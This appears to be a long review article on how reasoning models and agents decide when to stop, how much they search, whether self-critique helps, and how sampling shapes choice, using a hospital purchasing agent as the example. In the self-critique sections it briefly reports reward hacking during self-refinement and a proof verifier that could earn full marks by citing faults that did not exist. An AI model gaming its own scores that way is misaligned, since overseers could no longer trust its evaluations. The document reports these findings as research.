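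Usually, no outside program stops the purchasing agent when it finds an acceptable supplier. Something else ends its reasoning, and that may have little to do with how good the supplier is.

A reasoning model finishes its chain of thought by writing a special end marker, which competes for probability with every other possible next token. *ThinkBrake* (2025) describes a way to make the model stop sooner. At the end of each sentence, it compares the marker with the most likely alternative and inserts the marker if

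log(probability of the alternative / probability of the marker) ≤ τ

With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15, the left side is log 2, or about 0.69, so a τ of 1 would end the reasoning there. Developers have many other such rules, and *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compares several of them. Similar rules determine when to stop collecting votes from repeated attempts.

| Rule | Thinking ends when | Kind of stopping |
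|---|---|---|
| Learned end marker | The model writes the marker | Whatever training has taught |
| Token budget | The text reaches a set length | Running out of time |
| Confidence threshold | A trial answer looks certain enough | Good enough, judged by confidence |
| Self-assessed sufficiency | The model judges that it has enough to answer | Good enough, judged by the reasoning so far |
| Stability of the answer | More thought could hardly change the answer | A cheaper route to the same answer |
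| Lower confidence threshold | Confidence isn't rising as it should | Giving up |

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) explains that under a token budget, the program adds the end marker and the words "Final Answer:" when the text reaches the limit, and the model has to give whatever answer it has. If that happens while the purchasing agent is still discussing B, the order may go to B even though B hasn't met any standard. A confidence rule called DEER instead prompts the model for a trial answer at turning points such as "Wait" and stops the reasoning if the model's confidence is high enough. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds the lower threshold, which saves the tokens a model would otherwise use on a question it can't solve. The stability rule, from *ESTAR* (2026), is meant to stop the reasoning at a point where the model would already give the answer it would reach after its full reasoning,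 so it is closer to optimal stopping than to satisficing.

Even the rules in the table that involve a "good enough" test don't quite match Simon's idea. An agent that stops when it is 90% sure that A is the best supplier has a threshold for its evidence, but it is still looking for the best supplier. Simon's chooser checks whether A is good enough, so it doesn't have to reconsider if C turns up just before the order goes out, as the first agent does.

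Confidence is also an imperfect proxy for correctness. *When Is Thinking Enough?* cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially when they are wrong, and that longer reasoning makes the overconfidence worse. A wrong answer can therefore reach the confidence threshold simply because the model kept reasoning.

The meaning of the learned end marker depends on training. If the reward is 1 for any program that passes its tests and 0 otherwise, a better program gets no extra reward, and training may well teach the model to stop at one that passes. If the reward increases with quality, the model has a reason to continue, though the marker it eventually produces looks the same.

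### Whether models settle for enough

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested whether language models can keep a quantity near a target without driving it ever higher. At each of 100 steps, the model saw the current level, its past actions and the resulting rewards, and chose how much to consume. Consumption earned a small reward and raised the level, which also fluctuated at random. If the level was more than 10 from the target, the model received a penalty of 10 for every unit of distance. Each model played each game ten times.

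Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to control. With two independent quantities, they sometimes behaved sensibly for dozens of steps and then drove one quantity far beyond its target. In the most extreme run shown, GPT-4o mini ended with the second quantity 10,978 above its target of 100. In a third game, with two totals that each gave diminishing returns, the models tended to put everything into one. A hint that balancing the totals was beneficial reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

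Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble runaway optimisers, though they make no claim about the mechanism. The extreme run doesn't look much like maximisation of the stated rewards. Near its end, the model earned about 300 a step for consuming and lost about 100,000 for being so far above the target. Its consumption rose by five at a time, from 10 to 15 to 20 and eventually to 325, with occasional interruptions. A model could produce this pattern simply by continuing the number series in its own history, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose list such self-imitation among their possible explanations.

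*BioBlue* has serious limits as a test of good-enough deliberation. Its two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, are small ones from 2024, and they had to answer with bare numbers, so they wrote no deliberation. The prompts instructed them to "optimise for the best rewards" rather than settle for a good-enough result. Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected runs to illustrate the failures and gave no overall failure rates. They leave open how reasoning models would perform, and nobody appears to have published results for such models on the same tasks.

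In other settings, agents that do write out their reasoning have trouble stopping at a good-enough result. In *SimulCost* (2026), models chose the settings for physics simulations and were told that each attempt cost money. Experts who read the logs found models that reached the required accuracy early but kept looking for the "optimal solution". A satisficer would have stopped there, and so would a maximiser that took the cost into account. Other models chose far finer settings than the task required.

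*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents with search tools often judged a result useless but kept querying the same way. Attempts to correct this mostly changed when the agents stopped, without making that depend on the evidence. When allowed to answer without evidence, one model answered before it had any real result on 55% of the questions where a failing source would have recovered after three attempts. Agents given a budget stopped at the deadline. In *HarnessBank* (2026), overrunning the reasoning budget was the main failure in four of six domains, but answering too early without checking was also a recurring problem.

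Stopping early is also weak evidence of satisficing. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested how models, including reasoning models, choose which candidates to test next when searching for good ones. The models explored too little because they lacked skill, not because they preferred to settle. They overreacted to weak signals, and a tool that gave them explicit uncertainty estimates only partly helped. A purchasing agent that orders from A after looking at two suppliers could have a standard that A meets, or could be bad at judging what a third quote would be worth.

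## How much searching written reasoning does, compared with explicit search

The four views differ on which options should appear in the purchasing agent's chain of thought. If the text is a search, it should go through the options systematically, reject options for a reason and take longer over harder problems. If the agent is completing a pattern, a few familiar answers should appear repeatedly, whatever else is available. If it is satisficing, it should stop at the first option that is good enough. If it chooses before writing the text, the options listed may have had no effect on the choice, so nothing can be predicted from how many there are.

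Researchers mostly test these predictions on puzzles, because a program can list every solution and check every step. Nobody can do that for most purchasing decisions, so the puzzle results are only a rough guide to them.

### A searcher that skips branches

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, compare a systematic searcher with one that sometimes overlooks a branch. Their example is a tree in which every decision has two options. It takes d decisions to reach the bottom, where m of the end points are solutions. With enough time, a systematic searcher always finds one. At each decision, the wanderer may overlook one of the two branches and everything beyond it. If q is the probability that it overlooks nothing at a given decision, its chance of success is

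1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

The chance that the route to one particular solution stays open is q^(d−1). The chance of losing that route is therefore 1 − q^(d−1), and the chance of losing all m routes is (1 − q^(d−1))^m. The table shows a wanderer that overlooks a branch at one decision in ten, so q is 0.9.

| Decisions | Success with one solution | Success with ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | Over 99.9% |
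| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 40 | 1.6% | 15% |

When a problem has only one solution, every ten extra decisions cut the wanderer's chance of success by about two-thirds. When it has ten solutions, the wanderer almost always succeeds if the problem takes ten decisions, but usually fails if it takes forty. A benchmark of short problems with many solutions would therefore make the wanderer look systematic.

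The formula treats the routes as independent, but solutions that share their early branches tend to get lost together, so the real chance can be lower. The formula is also hard to use as a test, because accuracy declines in the same way for any process with a small risk of error at each step, such as copying out a long number. So falling accuracy on harder puzzles doesn't show that a model searched badly, or that it searched at all.

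Lu and colleagues also examined the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models distilled from it, QwQ-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, making them write in a fixed format that a program could check. In a game that requires combining four numbers to make 24, one model kept retrying a calculation that came to 19. Another repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. When the models were asked to list every distinct ordering of some items, the share that each of the six found eventually fell as the number of orderings grew, and it fell sooner for the smaller models.

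### Search trees from newer models

All of those models are now old. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on Go problems in which the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. A language model turned each written chain into a tree of the moves considered and the verdicts on them. Human experts agreed with the extraction in 93% to 98% of checks. For comparison, the study also ran an unguided tree search and KataGo, a Go program in which a trained network guides the search. The table shows accuracy when each system had to propose its own candidate moves.

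| System | Easy problems | Medium problems | Size of tree on easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided tree search | 5% | 1% | About 7,800 nodes |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 28% | 11% | About 25 nodes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 21% | Only summaries available |
| KataGo | 49% | 46% | Not reported |

Kimi-K2.5, an open Chinese model, did much better than the unguided search while using a tree about 300 times smaller. Most of its advantage must come from knowing which few moves to consider. It searches very little in Vendrov's sense, where more candidates mean more search. A good player skips nearly all branches on purpose, so skipping a branch is not always a fault, contrary to what the wandering model assumes.

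Bai and colleagues also score each tree on how much of it is spent on the right first move and how early that move appears. On medium problems, Kimi scored 12 out of 100, the unguided search 14 and KataGo 48. Kimi spread its effort about as poorly as a program with no knowledge of Go, although the score partly tracks accuracy, because a tree that never contains the right move can't score well.

Kimi's effort also hardly changed with difficulty. Its trees had about 25, 26 and 27 nodes on easy, medium and hard problems, and stayed about five moves deep. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, report something similar for a logic problem in which the solver must decide whether a list of conditions can all be true together. The answer is usually yes when there are few conditions and no when there are many. A standard solver has to try far more possibilities in between,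 at about 4.26 conditions per variable. The branch counts that language models gave for their own reasoning had no such peak. However, the models gave these counts after answering, and the counts may be fabricated, so the Go trees are better evidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the strongest model in the Go comparison. The best models now are considerably more capable, and they may fail for different reasons. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 fill in hidden parts of long proofs. The models had trouble keeping everything consistent over hundreds of steps, and single steps were no longer the main difficulty.

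How much a chain branches also depends on the task. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as trees of intermediate results. On logic puzzles, the model wrote one long line of deductions that split into cases a few times. In the game of 24, it made many short attempts from the same starting point. When planning a series of actions, it wrote a single line that rarely branched, which looks more like writing out a plan than searching for one.

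On these tasks, a program could check whether each branch could still reach a correct solution. When the model abandoned a branch that could have succeeded and later returned to it, the detour typically took up 21% of the chain. Chains with such detours were about as likely to end correctly as others of the same length. Between a sixth and a third of failed attempts had already contained a correct solution. The search that Nwadike and colleagues define stops at the first state that passes its test, so in these cases the model's test was not working. The figures for abandoned branches are rough, because human annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps that the method flagged as giving up too soon.

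Words like "alternatively" are a poor guide to how well a model searches. Li and colleagues found that half of the steps a simple word-based detector flagged as giving up too soon left a branch that was already a dead end. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) found that wrong reasoning chains on logic problems contained more backtracking than right ones for all three models it tested.

### Which solution a model finds first

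Puzzles with several solutions test more directly whether a model is completing patterns or searching. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave four open models problems in which five items had to go into five slots. A list of exclusions left two, four or six valid solutions, and Hou and Tang told the models that any of them would do. Each model answered each problem 32 times.

On problems with six solutions, the most frequent one made up 58% to 72% of a model's valid answers, compared with about 26% expected from random choice. Models from different developers also had the same most frequent solution on 63% to 81% of problems. This is what pattern completion predicts. But when extra facts ruled out every solution except a neglected one, the models found it 95% to 100% of the time.

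Hou and Tang then used a simple search procedure to predict the favourites on new problems. The procedure starts with the item that has the fewest slots open to it, tries the slots in the order the prompt lists them, and returns the first complete solution. They compared it with a search that goes through the items in name order. Where the two led to different solutions, 42% to 48% of the three main models' answers matched the first procedure and 11% to 16% matched the second. Reversing the listed order of the slots shifted answers towards the newly predicted solution by about 40 percentage points.

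The models behave somewhat like a searcher that stops at the first success. This is consistent with satisficing, but a maximiser would stop there too, because every solution was equally good. Hou and Tang describe the models' outputs rather than what happens inside the network. The item with the fewest open slots is also the one the prompt mentions most often, so the models may start with it because it stands out. Either way, a purchasing agent with several acceptable suppliers may keep choosing the same one because of the order in which they are listed.

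### Candidates inside the activations

A model may compare some options without writing the comparison down. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. After each of the model's 30 loops through its layers, they could read off the answer it would give if it stopped there. On a question about how to classify starfish, its top answer changed from "fish" to "echinoderm".

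On 32% of 260 multiple-choice questions, the model favoured one answer for at least three loops and then switched to another. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question in 72% of switches, and the new answer was correct in 52%. The model's leanings kept changing for 54% more loops when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was correct, it never settled on an answer. Unlike Kimi on the Go problems, this model did more work on harder questions. It was also correct more often when it switched than when it didn't, whereas backtracking in the written logic chains was associated with failure.

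These results show candidates competing inside a network, but they are weaker evidence of search. The question supplied all four candidates, and a gradual weighing of evidence could change which one leads without any search. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that looped models often settle into a fixed cycle, and that each loop frequently resembles the computation of an ordinary network.

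Researchers have studied how far ahead ordinary transformers plan. Hanna and Ameisen found cases where a word the model had planned influenced its choice of the word just before it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for planning further ahead in rhyming couplets. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a probe at the end of the first line could often predict the rhyme that would end the second, about eight tokens later. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme.

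In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. A probe can therefore find what looks like a plan in a place where the model doesn't use it. Even in Gemma, the plan was a single target, with no sign of a comparison between several. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports evidence a little closer to search, which is that activations differ between exploring new ideas and exploiting ones the model has already found.

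### Putting a search program around the model

A separate program can keep track of the options that a written chain tends to lose. The best-known design is Tree of Thoughts, from 2023. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes it as a loop in which the model proposes several next steps and judges each partial solution, and the program keeps the best few. Suppose the purchasing agent must choose storage, supplier and delivery day, in that order, with three options for each, which makes 27 complete plans. If the program keeps the best two partial plans at every stage, the model judges 3 candidates at the first stage and 6 at each of the next two, or 15 in all.

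*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a program can keep a second branch in case the preferred one fails, but warns that the scoring can reintroduce premature commitment. Suppose one storage option is to rent an extra shelf, which costs money and achieves nothing until the agent uses it for early deliveries from supplier B. If the model scores partial plans by their cost so far, the program will drop the shelf at the first stage and never reach what may be the cheapest workable plan.

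Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, compared several methods on the same true-or-false questions, which leave out some common knowledge, such as that a professor is a teacher. In their own method, PACS, the model suggests a missing assumption and translates it into logic, and a logic solver checks whether the answer follows. If it doesn't, the program counts how many combinations of true and false are still possible and favours assumptions that leave fewer. PACS follows several lines of reasoning at once and gives the verdict that most of the finished lines reach.

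The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.3 70B, a model without reasoning training, on four sets of questions.

| Method | FOLIO | CosmosQA | QUAIL | Disamb-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 73% | 88% | 72% | 89% |
| Vote among 20 chains | 77% | 90% | 75% | 92% |
| Search that scores steps by their wording | 78% | 88% | 82% | 88% |
| PACS, search guided by a logic solver | 88% | 91% | 84% | 93% |
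| LLM-Tres, most probable proof | 63% | 51% | 56% | 56% |

The search that scored steps by their wording beat a single chain on two datasets and did no better on the others. It could also narrow the options, because the several lines of reasoning it kept were too similar. With a smaller Llama model, it never produced a correct answer on 16% of the FOLIO questions, compared with 6% for 20 independent chains and 3% for PACS.

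Cotnareanu and colleagues also tested a newer reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025. With voting, it got 82% on FOLIO and 80% on QUAIL, below PACS with the older Llama 3.3 70B. PACS with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched GPT-OSS-120B on both. The comparison includes only one reasoning model, which is well behind the current best. It shows that a search with a reliable checker can make up for a weaker model. But because PACS had a logic solver and GPT-OSS-120B did not, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from searching.

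Developers can also train a model to keep track of its own search. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes two 2024 projects, Stream of Search and Searchformer, that trained models on written-out search trees, including the failed attempts. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) trained models to split a search into smaller searches so that the text in use at any time stayed short. On Go positions, models using this format reproduced a solver's search correctly in 91.8% of cases, compared with 73.4% for models using an ordinary chain. Language models can therefore learn to search much more systematically than their usual reasoning suggests.

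### When the model supplies the numbers

In the set-up furthest from deciding in words, the model supplies probabilities and utilities, and a program uses them to choose the best action. DeLLMa, a method that Ollie Liu and colleagues published in 2024, roughly follows this design. The model lists the unknowns that matter to a decision and states how likely their possible values are. The program samples situations from these probabilities, and the model ranks how well different actions would turn out in them. The program then fits a utility function to the rankings and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

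The program can calculate everything correctly and still choose a wrong answer. LLM-Tres, in the last row of the table, estimates the probability of each added assumption, multiplies the probabilities along each proof, and takes its answer from the most probable proof. It did worse than a single chain of thought on all four sets of questions.

Cotnareanu and colleagues object that multiplying the probabilities treats the assumptions as independent. Suppose one proof needs five assumptions with a probability of 0.9 each, and a rival proof needs two with a probability of 0.8 each. The products are 0.59 and 0.64, so the rival ranks higher. But if the five assumptions are really one belief in different words, the first proof has a probability of 0.9 and should rank higher. Another weakness of LLM-Tres is that it considers only statements built from the question's own terms. PACS also depends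 on what the model supplies. Its gains were smallest on CosmosQA and Disamb-QA, and Cotnareanu and colleagues found more mistakes in the translation into logic on CosmosQA than on the other datasets.

An error in the numbers matters more when the options are close. When an on-time delivery is worth 100, supplier B leads A by only 5, so overstating B's delivery rate by more than five percentage points would reverse the order. If B charged 20 instead of 40, it would lead by 25, and only an error of more than 25 points would reverse the order. If the model's 80% for B is only an impression from a few complaints, the calculation makes the comparison look more precise than it is.

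A separate optimiser is most useful when the hospital has many combinations to compare and the numbers come from good records, as when it buys 200 products from 40 suppliers with limited storage. A written chain of reasoning would leave out most of those combinations. With only two glove suppliers, the model can do the calculation in a line of text, and the hospital would gain more from checking supplier B's delivery record than from using an optimiser.

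## Whether self-critique improves a decision step by step

The hospital could have its purchasing agent check its own decisions instead of adding an optimiser. *Self-Refine* (2023) describes the basic loop, in which one model writes a draft, criticises it, and uses the criticism to revise it. The loop repeats until a stopping condition holds, and needs only three prompts and no extra training. For example, the agent might draft an order from supplier B, object that B is often late, and switch the order to supplier A.

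The loop resembles hill climbing, a simple kind of explicit optimisation. A hill climber starts with one candidate, makes a small change, and keeps the change only if a score goes up. For example, a program could move a tenth of the glove order from A to B, recalculate the plan's expected utility, and undo the move unless that rises. The score never goes down, but the program can get stuck because it rejects any change that costs money before it saves any, such as renting an extra shelf.

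Without a recorded score, the self-critique loop replaces the old draft with the new one even if the new one is worse, so a good plan from the second round may be gone by the fourth. Using the same model as critic makes this more likely. If the agent drafted its order believing that B delivers on time in 95% of cases, it will probably still believe that when it checks the order.

### Repairing and spoiling answers

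A simple model treats every answer as either right or wrong. Let a be the chance that a revision spoils a right answer and b the chance that it repairs a wrong one. If a share p of answers is right before a round, the share afterwards is

p′ = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose each round of revision spoils a correct answer with probability a and repairs a wrong one with probability b. Accuracy p stops changing when revisions spoil as many answers as they repair, which happens at p = b/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, this limit is 75%, and each round closes 40% of the remaining gap. An agent that starts at 60% rises to 66% and then 69.6%, while one that starts at 80% with the same critic falls to 78% and then 76.8%. A hill climber with a perfectly reliable score never accepts a change for the worse, so a is 0 and the limit is 100%.

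The more accurate a model already is, the harder it is for revision to help. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, notes that revision raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it repairs (b) is more than p/(1 − p) times the share of right answers it spoils (a), where p is the model's initial accuracy. This multiplier is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a critic that spoils more than one in 19 right answers does net harm even if it repairs every wrong one.

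Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this model on eight language models and eight datasets, though not in every combination. They estimated the two rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. In their graphs, the predictions closely fit the measured accuracy. When they set the initial accuracy of Llama3-8B to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy always converged to the same level. With the prompt "Are you sure?", its accuracy on school mathematics fell from round to round. With a perfect checker that kept right answers from being changed, accuracy rose to 100%.

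*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicted the limits for a small reasoning model on five mathematics benchmarks with an average error of 2.88 percentage points. The error was at most 0.1 points on three of them, so it must have averaged about 7 points on the other two.

One reason for such misses could be that b doesn't stay constant. Suppose half of an agent's wrong answers come from slips that it repairs 60% of the time, and half from misunderstandings that it never repairs. In the first round, b is 0.3. In the second, it falls to about 0.17 because most of the remaining errors are misunderstandings. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models make a larger share of errors that are hard to correct. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68% after three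 rounds, while DeepSeek's stayed at 20% after the first.

### Early gains and where they came from

*Reflexion* (2023) reported that agents did better when they wrote down lessons from failed attempts, by 22 percentage points on simulated household tasks, 20 points on a question-answering benchmark, and up to 11 points on programming. But these agents received feedback from their environment and used it to write the lessons for their next attempt. A purchasing agent with such feedback would learn that last week's gloves had arrived late, which it could not have learned by rereading its own order.

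Without such feedback, the results were much worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) had GPT-4 revise its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. When the experimenters identified the wrong answers and let it revise only those, the number rose to 195. Reitich calculates that the unguided revision must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, while the guided revision corrected 4 of the 9 wrong answers.

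Models can find errors that they wouldn't have made themselves. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model shown its own first answer, which was always right, changed it 8.8% of the time. When the experimenters secretly substituted a wrong answer, the model changed it 74.5% of the time. A model's own mistakes can be harder to catch because they already looked right to it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that when a model answered a question wrongly without reasoning, it often gave the same wrong answer after a full chain of thought.

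### Tasks with a checkable answer

Later studies found that the effect of revision varies a lot between tasks. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. On the reading questions, all five revision instructions that Zhang compared lowered average accuracy, and a neutral one lowered it least. More forceful requests to switch answers led models to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

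In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used newer models and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The table gives rates calculated from their counts for two tasks. In the logic task, the model must satisfy every condition in a list at once. The expert questions are multiple-choice and come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge and reasoning.

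| Task and model | Spoiled (a) | Repaired (b) | Accuracy before and after | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 76% → 94% | 100% |
| Logic, DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5% | 68% | 79% → 93% | 99% |
| Expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 12% | 11% → 14% | 14% |
| Expert questions, DeepSeek V3.1 | 63% | 17% | 14% → 20% | 22% |
| Expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 16% | 34% → 35% | 37% |

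On the logic task, where a model can check a proposed solution one condition at a time, revising rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned most of its right answers, so revising was close to guessing again. On another reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues found larger gains on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify, though they relied on language models to rate verifiability.

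Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that self-revision generally amounts to generating a new answer, because it brings in no outside information that could reduce uncertainty. On multiple-choice mathematics, revision changed the accuracy of their five models by at most 1.4 percentage points, while human participants improved from 83% to 88%. Most of those models are from 2024, but Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5.2.

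Their argument about information doesn't cover every case. A logic problem already contains all the information needed to solve it, but the model lacks computation. A second pass provides more, which the model can use to check each condition. That would explain how Claude Haiku 4.5 got from 76% to 94% with no outside help. Checking its own work may well help the purchasing agent if it has added up an invoice wrongly, but rereading won't correct a wrong delivery rate for B.

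### Models trained to check themselves

Training can change how often a model corrects its wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewarded a model for improving on its first attempt at mathematics problems. After training, the model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5%, and the share of answers that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. Its second attempts were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first.

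Reasoning models often check their work without a separate prompt. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight of them did after reaching a first answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra text took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

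Training a model to check its work may improve its first answers, even if its later checks rarely change them. When Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on chains of thought with more checks in them, the models' first answers became 3.75 points more accurate on average, and their later checks added only 0.3 points. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly found that training a model only to verify its solutions made it better at solving problems.

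Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, went further by training a model to grade its own proofs. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for assessing its proofs accurately as well as for writing good ones, so it scored higher if it acknowledged a mistake than if it denied one. The verifier could get full marks by giving a bad proof the right low score while citing faults that did not exist, so they trained another checker to judge whether the faults were real.

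### Decisions about values and conduct

For many decisions, nobody can check whether a revision improved the answer or made it worse. If the purchasing agent changes an order from B to A because cancelled operations matter more than savings, whether the change is an improvement depends on how much more they matter. The two-state model still applies if the states are "order from A" and "order from B", but its limit then shows only which supplier the critic favours.

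Even when there is something to check a judgement against, revision can make it worse. Tao and colleagues had models read film reviews and guess the rating from 1 to 10 that each reviewer had given. Revising moved all five models' guesses further from the true ratings, but moved human participants' guesses closer. In Stav and colleagues' word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. The other four models improved, so the drop may be specific to Haiku.

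Better arguments don't necessarily mean better judgement either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model on moral dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated best. Its ratings agreed with those of human annotators. After training, its verdicts depended less on the order of presentation, but its moral judgement was no better. The study tested training rather than a self-critique loop run before each decision, but a critic that asks for stronger reasons applies a similar standard. Such a critic could easily give the purchasing agent a more persuasive defence of whichever supplier it had already picked.

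*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) proposes that moral self-correction is superficial. Instructions to self-correct can make a model's output more acceptable while leaving its internal activity largely unchanged, and they help most when the acceptable answer was already the model's top choice. This is a limitation if the aim is to change what the model would do in other situations, but it matters less to someone who only wants an offensive sentence removed from a letter. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) models repeated refinement as a series of ever smaller changes. These would happen whether the final version was good or bad, so it is not reassuring that the text eventually stops changing much.

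There is also evidence that deliberation can improve conduct. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studies models that act against their own moral judgement when they have an incentive to. In the two models that did this, thinking about what was at stake before acting moved the choice back towards the model's judgement more than an unrelated task of the same length did. For one of them, OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm alone produced about a third of the effect. Reasoning also reduced violations when there was no pressure, so some of the effect may be general caution. The models reasoned before acting, so they had no earlier choice to defend.

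The hospital could test whether critique can change a choice or only justifies it by running the loop twice, starting once with a draft order from A and once with a draft order from B. If each run ends with the supplier it started with, the critique had no effect on the choice. If both end with A, the critique did affect the choice, though someone still has to decide whether A is the better supplier.

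### When the loop counts as optimisation

The basic loop becomes an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense if a revision replaces the previous draft only when the model itself rates it as better. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) studies this version, which is hill climbing on a score the model gives its own work, and measures how biased that score is. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) found that a model judge's ratings and human ratings can diverge during refinement, as one would expect from selecting on a proxy score.

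Shao and colleagues' proof search is a much stronger optimiser. It starts with 64 proofs of a theorem and generates 64 critiques of each. In every round, it keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and writes new versions that respond to some of the critiques. It stops when a proof passes all 64 critiques, or after 16 rounds. The same model writes the proofs and the critiques, so optimisation doesn't require a separate critic. The search scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90.

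A loop can also improve answers without optimising. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a model with 8 billion parameters verify and revise its solutions many times, always replacing the old solution with the new one. Average accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 ones. Taking the most common final answer from many runs also solved five of nine problems that the model had previously failed to solve. A stricter version, which accepted a solution after it passed five checks in a row and gave up after ten failures in a row, solved only two of the nine. When the critic is unreliable, using its verdicts to decide when to stop can be worse than continuing to revise.

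The simplest way to make the hospital's loop an optimiser is to have a program do the scoring. After each revision, the program would calculate the plan's expected utility from invoices and delivery records and keep whichever version scored higher. Someone would first have to decide how much an on-time delivery is worth, since the choice between A and B depends on that value.

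## What sampling and voting do to a choice

The hospital could have its purchasing agent make the same decision many times from scratch and compare the results, instead of repeatedly revising one decision. The agent may choose supplier A on one run and supplier B on the next for an identical order, because the program around the model draws each token at random. Economists and psychologists call this stochastic choice and describe it with a probability for each option.

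### Odds, temperature and the Luce rule

Suppose the agent has to answer with a single token, A or B. The network gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the program turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax rule:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and τ is the temperature, which the model's operator can usually change. The odds of A against B are exp((u_A − u_B)/τ), so halving the temperature squares them. Odds of 3 to 1 at temperature 1 become 9 to 1 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that the agent picks A approaches 1.

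The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule of the same form in 1959. Each option has a fixed positive weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight of the options on offer. If supplier A has a weight of 3 and supplier B has a weight of 1, the agent picks A 75% of the time. If supplier C joins them with a weight of 1, A's share falls to 60%. Luce started from a condition that *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) calls the choice axiom. In this example, the chance of picking A from all three suppliers (60%) must equal the chance of picking either A or B from the three (80%) times the chance of picking A when only A and B are on offer (75%).

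The odds of A against B are 3 to 1 both with and without C. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) recounts Luce's proof that choices fit the rule if and only if they have this property. A weaker condition, regularity, requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another. Every random utility model, in which a chooser draws a utility function at random and takes the option with the highest utility, satisfies regularity. This is because adding an option can't give an existing option the highest utility in a draw where it didn't already have it.

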